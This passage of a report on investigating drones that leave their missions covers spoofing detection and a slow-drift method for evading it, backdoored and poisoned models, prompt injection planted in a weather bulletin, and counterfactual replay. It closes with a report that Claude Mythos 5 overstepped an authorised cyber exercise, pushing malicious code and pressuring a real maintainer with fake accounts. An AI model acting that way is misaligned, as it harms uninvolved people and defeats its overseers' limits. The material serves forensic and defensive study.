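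A score of 16 or more doesn't prove an attack, because chance produces one about once in 3,000 updates. At one update a second, a two-hour flight has 7,200 updates, so two or three of them should score that high without any attack. Chance is very unlikely to produce ten such scores in a row. Even then, *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) interprets a failed check only as significant evidence of an error that an attack could have caused. A faulty motion sensor can make the prediction wrong and produce the same gap.

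Some drones run this check in flight. In the design from *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination*, an alarm makes the drone stop using GPS and navigate by its motion sensors alone. Small errors in those sensors accumulate, so a false alarm could lead a drone off course. Investigators should look in the log for a switch from GPS to motion sensors before the drone went off course.

### How a slow attack escapes

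An attacker can keep every score low by moving the false position slowly. A drift of 1 m/s moves it only 1 m between one-second updates, but 1.8 km in 30 minutes. Each update also pulls the filter's next prediction toward the false position. If it closes a fifth of the gap between them each time, the gap settles at 5 m, where the correction cancels the metre the attacker adds. With an expected error of 25 m, a 5 m gap adds only 0.04 to the score.

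Adding up the scores can reveal some attacks that are too weak to notice in a single update, and *Safety Constrained Multi-UAV Time Coordination* includes a cumulative check for this purpose. That check might not help here, because over 1,800 updates the attack would add about 72 points to the total, while noise alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 85.

Averaging the gaps without squaring them works better, because squaring discards their direction. Random errors in opposite directions largely cancel, so over 1,800 updates the average should be within about two metres of zero. A steady 5 m gap would stand out clearly. (This calculation assumes that errors in successive updates are unrelated. Real errors often persist for a while, which makes the average less reliable.)

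A miscalibrated motion sensor can also cause a steady gap, so investigators need a reference that depends on neither the satellites nor the motion sensors, such as camera images of the terrain or a ground radar track. If the logged position is over a lake but the drone's camera shows a railway station, the logged position is wrong. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried terrain images for navigation, and investigators could compare such images with the saved camera frames.

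Newer detectors aim to catch slow attacks while the drone is still in the air. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, note that many existing methods have to collect enough samples first, which delays the alarm. In their experiments, their method was more accurate than conventional detectors and gave fewer false alarms. A delayed alarm matters less to an inquiry, which can use data from the whole flight.

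Drones flying in a group can compare their positions, but an attacker who shifts all the reported positions by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for a subtler trace, left because a nearby transmitter is at a slightly different distance and angle from each drone.

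This method depends heavily on the size of the formation. In simulation, a 300 m formation produced a trace about 123 times as strong as a 90 m one did. With 1 m of noise in the distance measurements, three versions of an earlier method left between 1.36 and 5.47 km² of a test map uncovered, while the new method left only one cell uncovered. The results are promising, but the trace fades as the transmitter moves farther away, and a drone flying alone can't use the method.

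### False commands on the control link

An intruder who takes over the control link can order the drone to go elsewhere. The basic test is to match every command in the aircraft's log with one in the ground station's outgoing log. An unmatched command may have come from an intruder, but investigators first have to check whether another authorised station sent it, whether software on the aircraft could have generated it, and whether the ground station's log is missing entries.

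Many links authenticate each command with a code that can be computed only with a secret key. If the drone obeyed a command with an invalid code, its software was at fault for accepting it. A valid code means the sender had the key or rebroadcast an old command. A well-designed link numbers its messages so the drone can reject repeats. A repeated number in the log would point to a rebroadcast.

Matching logs don't rule out an intruder who broke into the ground station and sent the command from there. Technology and Society lists malicious software and wireless hacking among the ways to take over a drone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* describes a computer virus that recorded the keystrokes of Predator and Reaper pilots at Creech Air Force Base in 2011. Investigators can test for an intruder by comparing the station's commands with a separate record of key presses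 and with the crew's voice recordings.

Evidence that someone intercepted a link doesn't show that they controlled the aircraft. In 2009 Iraqi militants used off-the-shelf software to download live video from US drones. They could watch the video because it was unencrypted, but this didn't enable them to send flight commands.

### Deceiving the camera

An attacker can fool a drone through its camera even when all the radio signals it receives are genuine. An inflatable tank may fool both a person and an object detector. Some printed patterns fool only the detector, because an attacker has used a computer to adjust them until a neural network gives the wrong label. A person may see an ordinary van with a strange patch on its roof.

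Investigators can run the saved camera frames through the detector that flew and cover parts of the image one at a time. If covering a small patch restores the correct label, that patch contributed to the error. It could still be a patch of snow or glare, so someone needs to examine the object itself or photographs from other angles. Finding the same odd pattern on several vehicles would be much stronger evidence of deception. (If a pattern triggers an error in only one particular model, investigators also have to consider a backdoor.)

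Investigators can also detect a decoy by its size. A system like Scaleout's, which judges distance by an object's apparent width, will place a decoy half as wide as the real vehicle at twice its true distance. Investigators can compare this estimate with the distance they calculate from the drone's height and camera angle. They should first check the table of vehicle widths, because a wrong entry would cause the same mismatch.

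### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA stealth surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its control link, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as though it had reached its base in Afghanistan. He said that the landing site's altitude differed from the base's by a few metres, and that this explained the damage to the drone's underside.

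The Christian Science Monitor reported in a second article that American experts doubted almost every step. Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh thought Iran's air defences weren't good enough to detect a stealth drone. John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group, pointed out that the drone used encrypted GPS signals, which are much harder to fake. Most experts thought the drone had more likely malfunctioned and glided to a rough landing. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous".

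Some of these objections have possible answers. A Russian-made system that Iran had recently acquired might have detected the drone's radio transmissions, even if radar couldn't detect its airframe. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", but they mention a conjecture that the drone was programmed to fall back on civilian GPS, in which case an attacker could have jammed the encrypted signals and spoofed the civilian ones. Other engineers have objected that the RQ-170 navigates mainly by its motion sensors. That would make spoofing harder, though it might still work if the drone used satellite positions to correct those sensors.

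The aircraft's condition doesn't settle the dispute. Iran argued that an uncontrolled landing would have damaged it more, while American experts noted that banners hid the landing gear, where such damage might be visible.

The drone's log could provide much stronger evidence of what happened. If the engineer was right, it should show the control link failing, then a switch to civilian GPS signals and a normal landing at what the drone recorded as its Afghan base. If the cause was a mechanical failure, the log should show the fault before the descent, with the drone's recorded position still in Iran. Neither government has released a log that outsiders could use to check these explanations. The White Sands trial the following year made takeover by spoofing more believable in general, but the trial is weak evidence about the RQ-170 because its target relied on civilian GPS.

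### Drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states

Several Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia have come down in neighbouring countries since 2025. Investigators there had to consider whether Ukraine had targeted those countries, Russia had deliberately redirected the drones, or jamming meant to protect Russian sites had sent them off course.

The clearest finding comes from Finland, where four drones came down in March and April 2026. Internazionale's *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026) quotes the Finnish Border Guard as saying that the drones had not been aimed at Finland and that strong jamming of satellite navigation in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course.

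Finnish authorities examined the drones, analysed tracking data and exchanged information with Ukraine and other countries, according to Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*. Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga at the time, so the drones were plausibly headed there. Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports that all four were the same type and carried several kilograms of explosives.

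Investigators reconstructed the drones' routes over the Gulf of Finland. But Jyri Siitari, who led the Border Guard's investigation, told Demokraatti that his agency couldn't know exactly where or how Ukraine had launched them, and that Ukraine doesn't share such information. Without the planned routes, investigators couldn't measure how far each drone had strayed. The finding that Ukraine hadn't targeted Finland is therefore based on circumstantial evidence, which is fairly strong.

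Estonian investigators had less evidence after a drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station in March 2026. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that the head of Estonia's Internal Security Service confirmed within days that the drone was Ukrainian. But ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that the later inquiry couldn't establish its origin from the fragments. The security service found no sign of a deliberate act against Estonia, but that doesn't show that jamming caused the crash.

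An earlier Estonian inquiry identified a drone that crashed in Tartu County in August 2025 as Ukrainian. ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County* reports that it had probably entered Latvia from Russia and continued in a straight line into Estonia. A drone could fly that path if it held its heading after losing satellite navigation, or if it followed a false position with a steady error. Investigators couldn't establish the drone's full route or who was responsible, and they closed the case because they couldn't get help from Russia.

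Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that a Ukrainian official claimed Russia was using spoofing to divert Ukrainian drones into the Baltic states. A Ukrainian Foreign Ministry spokesperson also called the diversions deliberate, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). According to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026), the Estonian military cited heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time of the May 2026 shootdown. The military's account supports interference as a cause but doesn't establish that Russia meant to send the drone into Estonia.

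Signal recordings and the drones' planned targets could help distinguish deliberate redirection from a by-product of jamming. If spoofing made every drone compute a position 50 km east of its true one, each would end up 50 km west of its target. Drones that had lost satellite navigation should scatter more, depending on the wind and their sensor errors. A consistent shift wouldn't prove that anyone chose where the drones came down, because a spoofer protecting a port could also cause one. Evidence that operators tracked individual drones and adjusted the false signals to steer them would be much more convincing.

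### What a clean result shows

*Towards Resilient UAV* takes a passed consistency check to mean that there isn't enough evidence of an attack. A pass is more reassuring if the check could have detected even a small attack.

Suppose the flight in the slow-drift example had lasted only ten minutes. Averaging 600 updates would reduce the random error to about 1 m, so a 99.9% limit would be about 3.4 m. A drift of 0.67 m/s would produce a steady gap of that size and move the false position by about 400 m in ten minutes. Slower drifts would usually pass the check. Passing is therefore weak evidence against spoofing if the drone crossed its boundary by 300 m. If it crossed by 5 km, passing would make this kind of slow spoofing an unlikely explanation, although the attacker might have used another kind.

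Checks for jamming, spoofing, false commands and visual deception can rule out those kinds of interference only as far as the tests can detect them. Even if a drone passes them all, an undetected fault, a wrong setting or a model that someone altered before the flight could still have sent it across the boundary, so the results don't show that it chose to leave.

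## Testing whether the model was tampered with

Suppose a saboteur at a subcontractor has trained a drone's policy to fly to a certain airfield whenever its camera picks up a particular marking on a roof. One day the marking appears. The sensors are accurate, the mission file is correct and nobody is interfering with the radio signals. The drone corrects for wind, avoids obstacles and lands at that airfield.

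By the test described earlier, this drone has a learned goal, because "reach that airfield" predicts its behaviour in new conditions whenever the marking is in view. The goal is in the network, but an enemy put it there. Tampering is therefore the hardest explanation to distinguish from a goal that arose in ordinary training. Investigators can't tell the two apart from the flight alone, so they also have to examine the model's history.

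### Comparing the fielded model with the approved one

The quickest check is to compare the hash of the model that flew with the hash of the version the armed force approved. If they match, nobody changed the file after approval. But if a saboteur altered the model before approval, the hashes would still match.

The check also depends on where the reference hash came from. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. An intruder who replaced the model on a supplier's server could also have replaced the hash beside it. A hash that the acceptance-testing team computed and signed is a much better reference.

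Even if the model file is genuine, the software that runs it may have been altered. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a model consists of weights (its learned numbers) and the code that runs them, and that attackers can tamper with either. The team should therefore also compare hashes for the control software and settings, and scan the code for ordinary malware.

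If the model hashes differ, the team should compress the approved model with the tools engineers used for the drone's chip, then compare the hashes again. If they still differ, the team can subtract one model's weights from the other's. Tanveer altered roughly 5,600 of the 2.78 billion parameters in the language model Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position tested, so a short test of its behaviour would have missed the change. Subtracting the weights revealed a large outlier. Investigators need a trusted copy of the original to make this comparison.

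### Tracing the data and the suppliers

If the hashes match, investigators have to look at what happened before approval. They list everyone who could have altered the model or its training data, including the company that trained the original network, the contractors who labelled images, and the engineers who later adapted or compressed the network. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a similar list and warns against treating a supplier's nationality as evidence of a backdoor, which people may be tempted to do in a military inquiry.

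The team then searches the training data. Reading a random sample is unlikely to help, because a very small amount of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They did not see it work with 100 documents.

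For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the training set had roughly 155 million documents. Someone who read 100,000 of them chosen at random would have about a 15% chance of finding even one poisoned document.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than flying to a particular airfield, so the figure of 250 may not apply to a weapon. But the more general finding, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, also held in 161 training runs in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), which tested a backdoor that made AI agents take harmful actions. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a huge dataset will dilute the effect of poisoned examples.

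It makes more sense to search for training examples connected with the departure. Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose training data should not contain a picture of a person on a crossing with the label "accelerate". For the drone that flew to the airfield, investigators would look for simulator runs that reward landing there and for images of the roof marking. A single wrong label could be a mistake, but two hundred similar ones from the same contractor would be hard to explain that way.

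Even a thorough search of the training data can miss tampering. The manufacturer may have started from a network that another company trained on unreleased data. A saboteur may have removed the poisoned examples after training, or edited the weights directly, as Tanveer did, which leaves no trace in the data.

### Looking for a trigger

In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that a language model could behave normally until a trigger appeared, and that several kinds of safety training failed to remove this hidden behaviour, or backdoor. People now call such models "sleeper agents". Souly and colleagues later found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted. Retraining a drone's model after delivery might therefore weaken a backdoor, but investigators can't assume that it removed one.

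To find a trigger, investigators compare the departure with earlier flights and list everything that was new, such as the date, the place, an object in view or an unusual radio message. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that worked normally until the computer's date reached 2026. In at least 99.6% of requests with that trigger, the agents sent out the user's login details alongside the work the user had asked for. A fleet with this kind of backdoor should depart from its missions on the same day, although a date error in ordinary software could have the same effect.

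Every flight has many features that no earlier flight had, so a new feature is only a lead. Investigators can test it by adding it to recordings of normal flights. If the policy flies 50 recorded missions correctly in the simulator, but goes to the airfield in 48 of them once they add the roof marking, the marking is almost certainly part of the cause.

That result alone doesn't prove sabotage, because a drone with a misgeneralised goal also departs only in certain conditions. If the training records show that neither the marking nor the airfield appeared in the manufacturer's simulator, ordinary training could hardly have connected them. Unfamiliar objects can make a network behave oddly, but they are unlikely to make the drone fly to the same airfield 48 times.

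This search can fail if the trigger is a combination of features. Matsuoka's possible triggers include combinations of two or three terms and conditions that build up over several exchanges. Twenty new features give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test.

A substitute for the real trigger may also have no effect. Microsoft found that part of a trigger phrase was often enough to activate a backdoor. But the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) identified phrases close in meaning to a model's trigger, including "you are now deployed", and none of them activated the backdoor. If investigators paint a similar marking on another roof and nothing happens, the original marking may still be the trigger. They should use the recorded camera frames wherever they can.

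### What an image network has learned to recognise

Schneider and Breitinger try to determine whether an AI system caused an incident and, if so, what triggered its action. They focus on systems that are "malicious by design", meaning that someone built, trained or altered them to do harm. They assume the investigator can read values from the suspect system's memory while it runs but doesn't have its source code. Someone examining a captured drone might be in the same position.

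In one imagined case, a drone films football matches and is meant to keep the referee in view. An attacker has also trained it to recognise one player's shirt number, so that it can drop on that player in what looks like an accident. The investigator feeds similar footage to the system and records how strongly its internal units react to each person. A program sorts the units into 500 groups, so that units in the same group react alike. For each group, it picks the six images that produce the strongest reaction in a typical unit. The investigator then looks for groups in which all six images share something suspicious, such as the number 10.

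This worked well when an untampered drone only had to tell the referee from everyone else. The untampered networks contained no groups that responded consistently to a shirt number, even though their training images included shirt numbers. In the tampered networks, a few percent of the features in the later layers responded this way.

The method was less decisive when the legitimate task also involved telling shirt numbers apart. Untampered networks then had some suspicious features too, and their average score in the top layers was 0.4, compared with 1.3 for tampered networks. An investigator couldn't interpret either score without a clean network for comparison. The same problem would arise with a military drone that legitimately recognises many kinds of vehicle, if a saboteur had added one more kind for it to recognise.

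In another case, a drone should drop parcels on a landing pad, but an attacker has trained it to drop one on a person. Schneider and Breitinger studied this case using a standard collection of small pictures in place of drone footage. They trained 30 networks without tampering, 30 after replacing the pictures that should trigger a drop with the attacker's, and 30 after adding the attacker's pictures to the proper ones. The overall error rate was about 44% for all three sets, so it didn't show which networks had been tampered with.

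The error rate for pictures that should trigger a drop was more informative. It was 40.1% for the untampered networks and 99.3% for those with replaced pictures, which could barely recognize a landing pad any more. The networks with added pictures had an error rate of 42.1%, too close to normal to arouse suspicion. So a drone that still does its proper job well may also have learned to do something else.

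To find the added behaviour, the investigator runs many sets of pictures through the network and checks which sets tend to produce a drop. With pictures similar to the attacker's, the drop action typically ranked fourth among 97 possible outputs, compared with twelfth for unrelated pictures. The rankings varied widely, so an investigator can use a high rank to decide where to look next, but it isn't conclusive.

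Schneider and Breitinger also tried to use a network's internal reactions to identify which class of picture had been left out of its training. They succeeded every time with one type of network and in 70% to 90% of cases with another. An investigator could use this method to check whether a drone's detector had learned a class of target that its maker never listed.

These results come from small, fairly inaccurate image networks and cover only tampering through training data. The researchers left policies trained by trial and error to future work. Their methods show what a network recognises, but not who trained it to recognise that.

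### Retraining from clean data

Investigators usually have to train a clean network themselves. They remove the suspicious data, get fresh copies of the rest from a trusted source and repeat the manufacturer's training procedure. The new model won't be identical to the old one even without tampering. Schneider and Breitinger explain in *Towards AI Forensics* (2020), an earlier version of their paper, that training starts from random numbers, takes examples in random order and runs on hardware that can give slightly different results each time. The hashes will differ, so investigators have to compare the models in other ways.

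Comparing the models on ordinary tasks can be misleading. Tanveer reports that two copies of the language model GPT-2, trained on the same text with different random seeds, differed by an average of 0.0566 on a standard measure of how far predictions diverge. The altered Phi-2 differed from its original by only 0.000015, several thousand times less. The ratio is only a rough guide because GPT-2 and Phi-2 are different models, but it shows that harmless retraining can change ordinary behaviour far more than sabotage does.

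The recorded inputs from the departure make a better test. Suppose the team trains ten clean models and gives each one those inputs. If the fielded model heads for the airfield every time and none of the clean ones do, the likely cause is something in the removed data or the original training run. If all ten head for the airfield, ordinary training probably produced the behaviour, and a learned goal or a specification error becomes more plausible. If four do, the behaviour depends partly on chance in training, and a team that trained only one clean model could draw the wrong conclusion.

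This comparison works only if the new models are clean. If the team starts from the same downloaded network as the manufacturer, it may copy a backdoor into all ten. Poisoned training examples that nobody noticed would have the same effect. In either case, the team could mistake sabotage for an ordinary learned goal.

### A proof that some backdoors escape testing

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors if some standard assumptions in cryptography are true. One of the proofs uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone with the key can change any input slightly so that the backdoored model gives a different answer. For anyone without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original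 would be as hard as forging a signature.

This result applies to any model, but it assumes the tester can only supply inputs and observe outputs. An investigator who can examine the weights might notice the mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which even access to the weights and training data doesn't help. They proved it only for certain simple types of model, such as networks with one hidden layer, and not for the deep networks common in drones. In this version the saboteur uses clean data and the normal training program and interferes only with the random numbers, so a search of the training data would find nothing.

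The proof is more discouraging for someone approving a model than for someone investigating a departure. Before deployment, a tester would have to guess an input that activates the backdoor. After a departure, the drone's log may contain that input, and investigators could run the recorded frame through the fielded model and several clean ones to see whether the outputs differ. The log has to contain the exact frame, because video compression could erase a slight change. Even a different output wouldn't prove tampering, since deceptive patterns like those described earlier can also cause errors in a clean network.

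### How well scanners work

A saboteur may not use a method as sophisticated as the ones in the proof. Researchers have built scanners that check for common signs of a backdoor, mainly in language models. Microsoft found that a trigger tends to draw a model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and that it makes the output much less random. Backdoored models also tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, sometimes including the trigger. Microsoft's scanner extracts these fragments and ranks the likely triggers, even if investigators don't know what the backdoor does.

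Matsuoka reports that this scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, but a backdoor that steers a drone would have to vary its commands with the wind and terrain. Microsoft tested only language models, so the results don't apply to a camera detector or a flight policy.

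Tanveer built a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A "backdoored" verdict is therefore informative, but a "suspicious" verdict means very little, and the scanner can't clear a model.

A high reported accuracy can also come from an easy test. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy, but the test used 40 responses from one model, and the researchers already knew the trigger. They were detecting responses that the trigger had changed, which is easier than finding an unknown backdoor.

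After a departure, investigators at least know which forbidden action to look for, and two of the methods in *SilentCall* use that knowledge. One is a monitor that examines each action an agent is about to take. It caught every attempt to send out login details and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. But every malicious action was the same command, so the monitor might do worse against varied commands. Investigators could run the same kind of monitor over an agent's saved log.

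The other method raises the randomness of the model's output, which can bring out the hidden behaviour without the trigger. At one of these higher settings, a model with 4 billion parameters tried to send out login details in about 13 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations. Pallakonda and colleagues also detected the backdoor by comparing the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way.

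Standard tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models with 8 billion parameters scored, on average, within one percentage point of the original model across 18 benchmarks. Good scores reported by a manufacturer on such tests are therefore weak evidence against a backdoor.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied how backdoors work inside language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The triggers made the models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. So if part of a drone's network reacts to the roof marking, investigators should disable that part and see whether the drone still heads for the airfield.

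Nearly all of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Matsuoka cautions that such demonstrations don't show that any particular released model is malicious. An investigator needs specific evidence of tampering, because a hypothetical backdoor could explain almost any departure from the mission.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection can also make a language-model agent leave its task, even if nobody has altered the model. Suppose an agent that plans drone searches receives a weather bulletin every morning, and someone adds a line in white text on a white background telling the agent to extend the search across the border. The agent treats the line as an order and sends the drones there.

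Matsuoka distinguishes hidden instructions from backdoored weights, altered memory and altered agent software. All four can leave the same record of actions, but identifying each one requires different evidence. For hidden instructions, the main evidence is the input record, which should contain everything the agent received, in order and in its original form. A screenshot of the bulletin would look normal, but the text in the file would include the extra line.

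Investigators find the first action outside the task and work backwards through the inputs. If the bulletin arrived at 09:14 and the larger search area first appeared in the plan at 09:15, they would examine the bulletin first. They would then remove the line from the bulletin and generate the plan again to see whether the search area returned to normal.

Giving the same bulletin to a clean model also helps distinguish a hidden instruction from a backdoor trigger. A hidden instruction states what the agent should do, so it may mislead a clean model too. A trigger can be as ordinary as a date, and Matsuoka points out that it may do nothing in a system without the backdoor. A backdoor is therefore more likely if only the fielded model responds to a harmless-looking phrase. If the phrase is an explicit order, the clean model may just be better at ignoring such orders.

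The instruction may not be in that day's inputs. An agent with long-term memory could have read it weeks earlier and saved it, or the instruction could be in a document the agent looks up only for certain missions. Investigators therefore need the agent's memory, its reference documents and the descriptions of its tools, as well as the messages it received before the departure. If they replace the model but leave the instruction in memory, the new model may send the drones across the border again.

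## Re-running the system with one thing changed

In a counterfactual test, investigators rerun the system from a point before it departed from its mission, change one thing and record whether it still departs. Removing the extra line from the weather bulletin and generating the plan again is one example. By this stage investigators usually have a list of suspicious circumstances, such as a noisy radio link, an ambiguous order and an unfamiliar truck beside the road. The test can show which of them made a difference.

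Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that only re-running a language-model agent with one thing changed can show why it failed. Researchers commonly have a person or another model read the finished log and name the cause, but someone who only reads the log can't tell a cause from something that happened at the same time. If a drone turned while its battery was low and its link was noisy, the log records both conditions but doesn't show whether either caused the turn.

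### Start with a replay that changes nothing

A replay runs the system again from recorded inputs or from a point in its log. If a replay with no changes doesn't reproduce the original behaviour, investigators can't trust a replay with one change either.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that a replay can seem accurate even when it differs from the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which software tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so that no model's behaviour could affect the result. When they restored a state five times, the five copies always behaved identically. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened even though the saved files had identical hashes and the programs had started from the right seed.

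The missing item was the position in the sequence of random numbers. A seed fixes the whole sequence, but the original run had already used part of it, while every copy started again from the first number. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 states matched. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the error, and neither would checking only the final result, which was the same every time.

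Exact replay is not always possible, especially when a company runs the model on its own servers. Investigators then have to compare rates over many runs, as they would if the seed were missing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses a stricter question for agents that control outside equipment: what would have happened under the same conditions if the user had given another instruction. For a drone, that means the same wind, the same jamming and the same random numbers. Investigators need that answer to tell whether a clearer order would have saved a particular aircraft, but whoever decides whether the rest of the fleet can fly needs the rates.

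Replaying a run unchanged also shows how often a departure goes away by itself. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether AI models could find and repair the decisive mistake in another agent's failed run. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action and subtracts that success rate from the repaired one, so a repair gets no credit for runs that would have succeeded anyway.

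They began with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had also failed when it tried them afresh. They discarded 16 of these because the agent succeeded in more than one of five restarts with nothing changed. An investigator with only one departure to explain can't discard it. If the departure recurs in only two of ten unedited replays, its absence from five edited ones is only weak evidence that the edit prevented it.

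Canale and Soulis also point out that a repair can work without removing the original cause. An order to land would end almost any departure, whether the cause was a wrong coordinate or a learned goal. The change therefore has to remove the suspected cause and leave the rest of the mission unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a drone followed a road out of its patrol area and across a border, to a truck at the road's end. Investigators can move the road and the truck separately in a simulator. They first move the end of the road two kilometres north and leave the truck where it was.

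| Explanation | Where the drone should go when only the road's end moves | Another change that should stop the departure |
|---|---|---|
| It learned to reach the ends of roads | To the new end of the road | Removing the road |
| The mission file contains a wrong coordinate | To the old place | Correcting the coordinate |
| A lost-link routine sent it to an outdated base | To the old place | Keeping the radio link working |
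| Spoofing shifted its computed position | Along the old course | Supplying true positions from a radar track |
| The detector mistook the truck for a target | To the truck | Substituting a vehicle that the detector labels correctly |
| A roof marking set off a backdoor | Wherever the saboteur trained it to go | Removing the marking |

If investigators move the object, a drone that has learned to seek it should follow, while a drone with a wrong coordinate will still fly to the original spot. But a drone that follows the object doesn't necessarily have an unintended goal. If its detector has mislabelled a truck as a radar vehicle, the drone will follow the truck while correctly carrying out an order to pursue radar vehicles. The move also has to be small, because a drone that had learned to seek road ends might never find the road's new end if it is too far away for the camera to see.

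Moving an obstacle in the simulator can show whether a drone entered closed airspace as a shortcut or to reach something inside it. If a drone cuts through a closed area on its way to photograph a bridge, investigators can shift that area so that it no longer lies on the direct line to the bridge. The drone should now stay out of the closed area if it was taking the shortest route, but should still go in if it was heading for something inside.

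Investigators can change the order given to the agent in the same way, as the test of ambiguous shutdown instructions did. When they suspect both the order and something the agent read, they need to change each one separately and then both together. *AgentSentry* (2026) does this to detect hidden instructions. It replays a step in four combinations, using either the user's real request or a neutral substitute with either the original incoming material or a cleaned version. The agent produces its next action each time, but the software doesn't carry it out.

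Suppose the agent that read the altered weather bulletin is run 20 times with each combination of order and bulletin. If it extends the search across the border in about 19 of 20 runs with the original bulletin, whichever order it has, and almost never with the cleaned one, the bulletin is the cause. If the order makes that difference and the bulletin makes none, the order is the cause. If the agent crosses the border only when it has both the original order and the original bulletin, correcting either would have prevented the departure.

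### The British investigation of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published one of the most thorough uses of this method. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well language-model agents could break into computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

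Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was responsible for the most serious case. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst one, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

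During the attack the model called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This might have been an honest mistake, and the model might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation by changing what the model knew (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI, October 2026).

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task it periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and made several versions of it. In every version they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two. These included statements that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the link to the exercise was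 a coincidence of names, and that the attack would affect real people.

They ran each of the nine versions 25 times, with up to 50 turns per run. To keep the model away from real people, they connected it to simulated tools. Whenever it issued a command, a second language model, which had no internet access, wrote a realistic reply, based where possible on the incident records. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model directly whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

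With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But its conduct didn't change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. This is strong evidence that an honest mistake isn't the whole explanation, because the model kept attacking after receiving the facts that should have corrected it, and could state those facts when asked.

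The result has some limits. The investigators counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts, and they relied on a language model, Claude Opus 5, to classify the runs. The edited summary still listed further steps of the attack as things to do next, so part of the persistence may come from a tendency to follow an existing plan. Deleting those steps while leaving the facts unchanged would help to measure that. All 25 runs also started from a point that the model reached in only some of the original 43, so 25 out of 25 is how often it continued from that point, not how often it would begin an attack.

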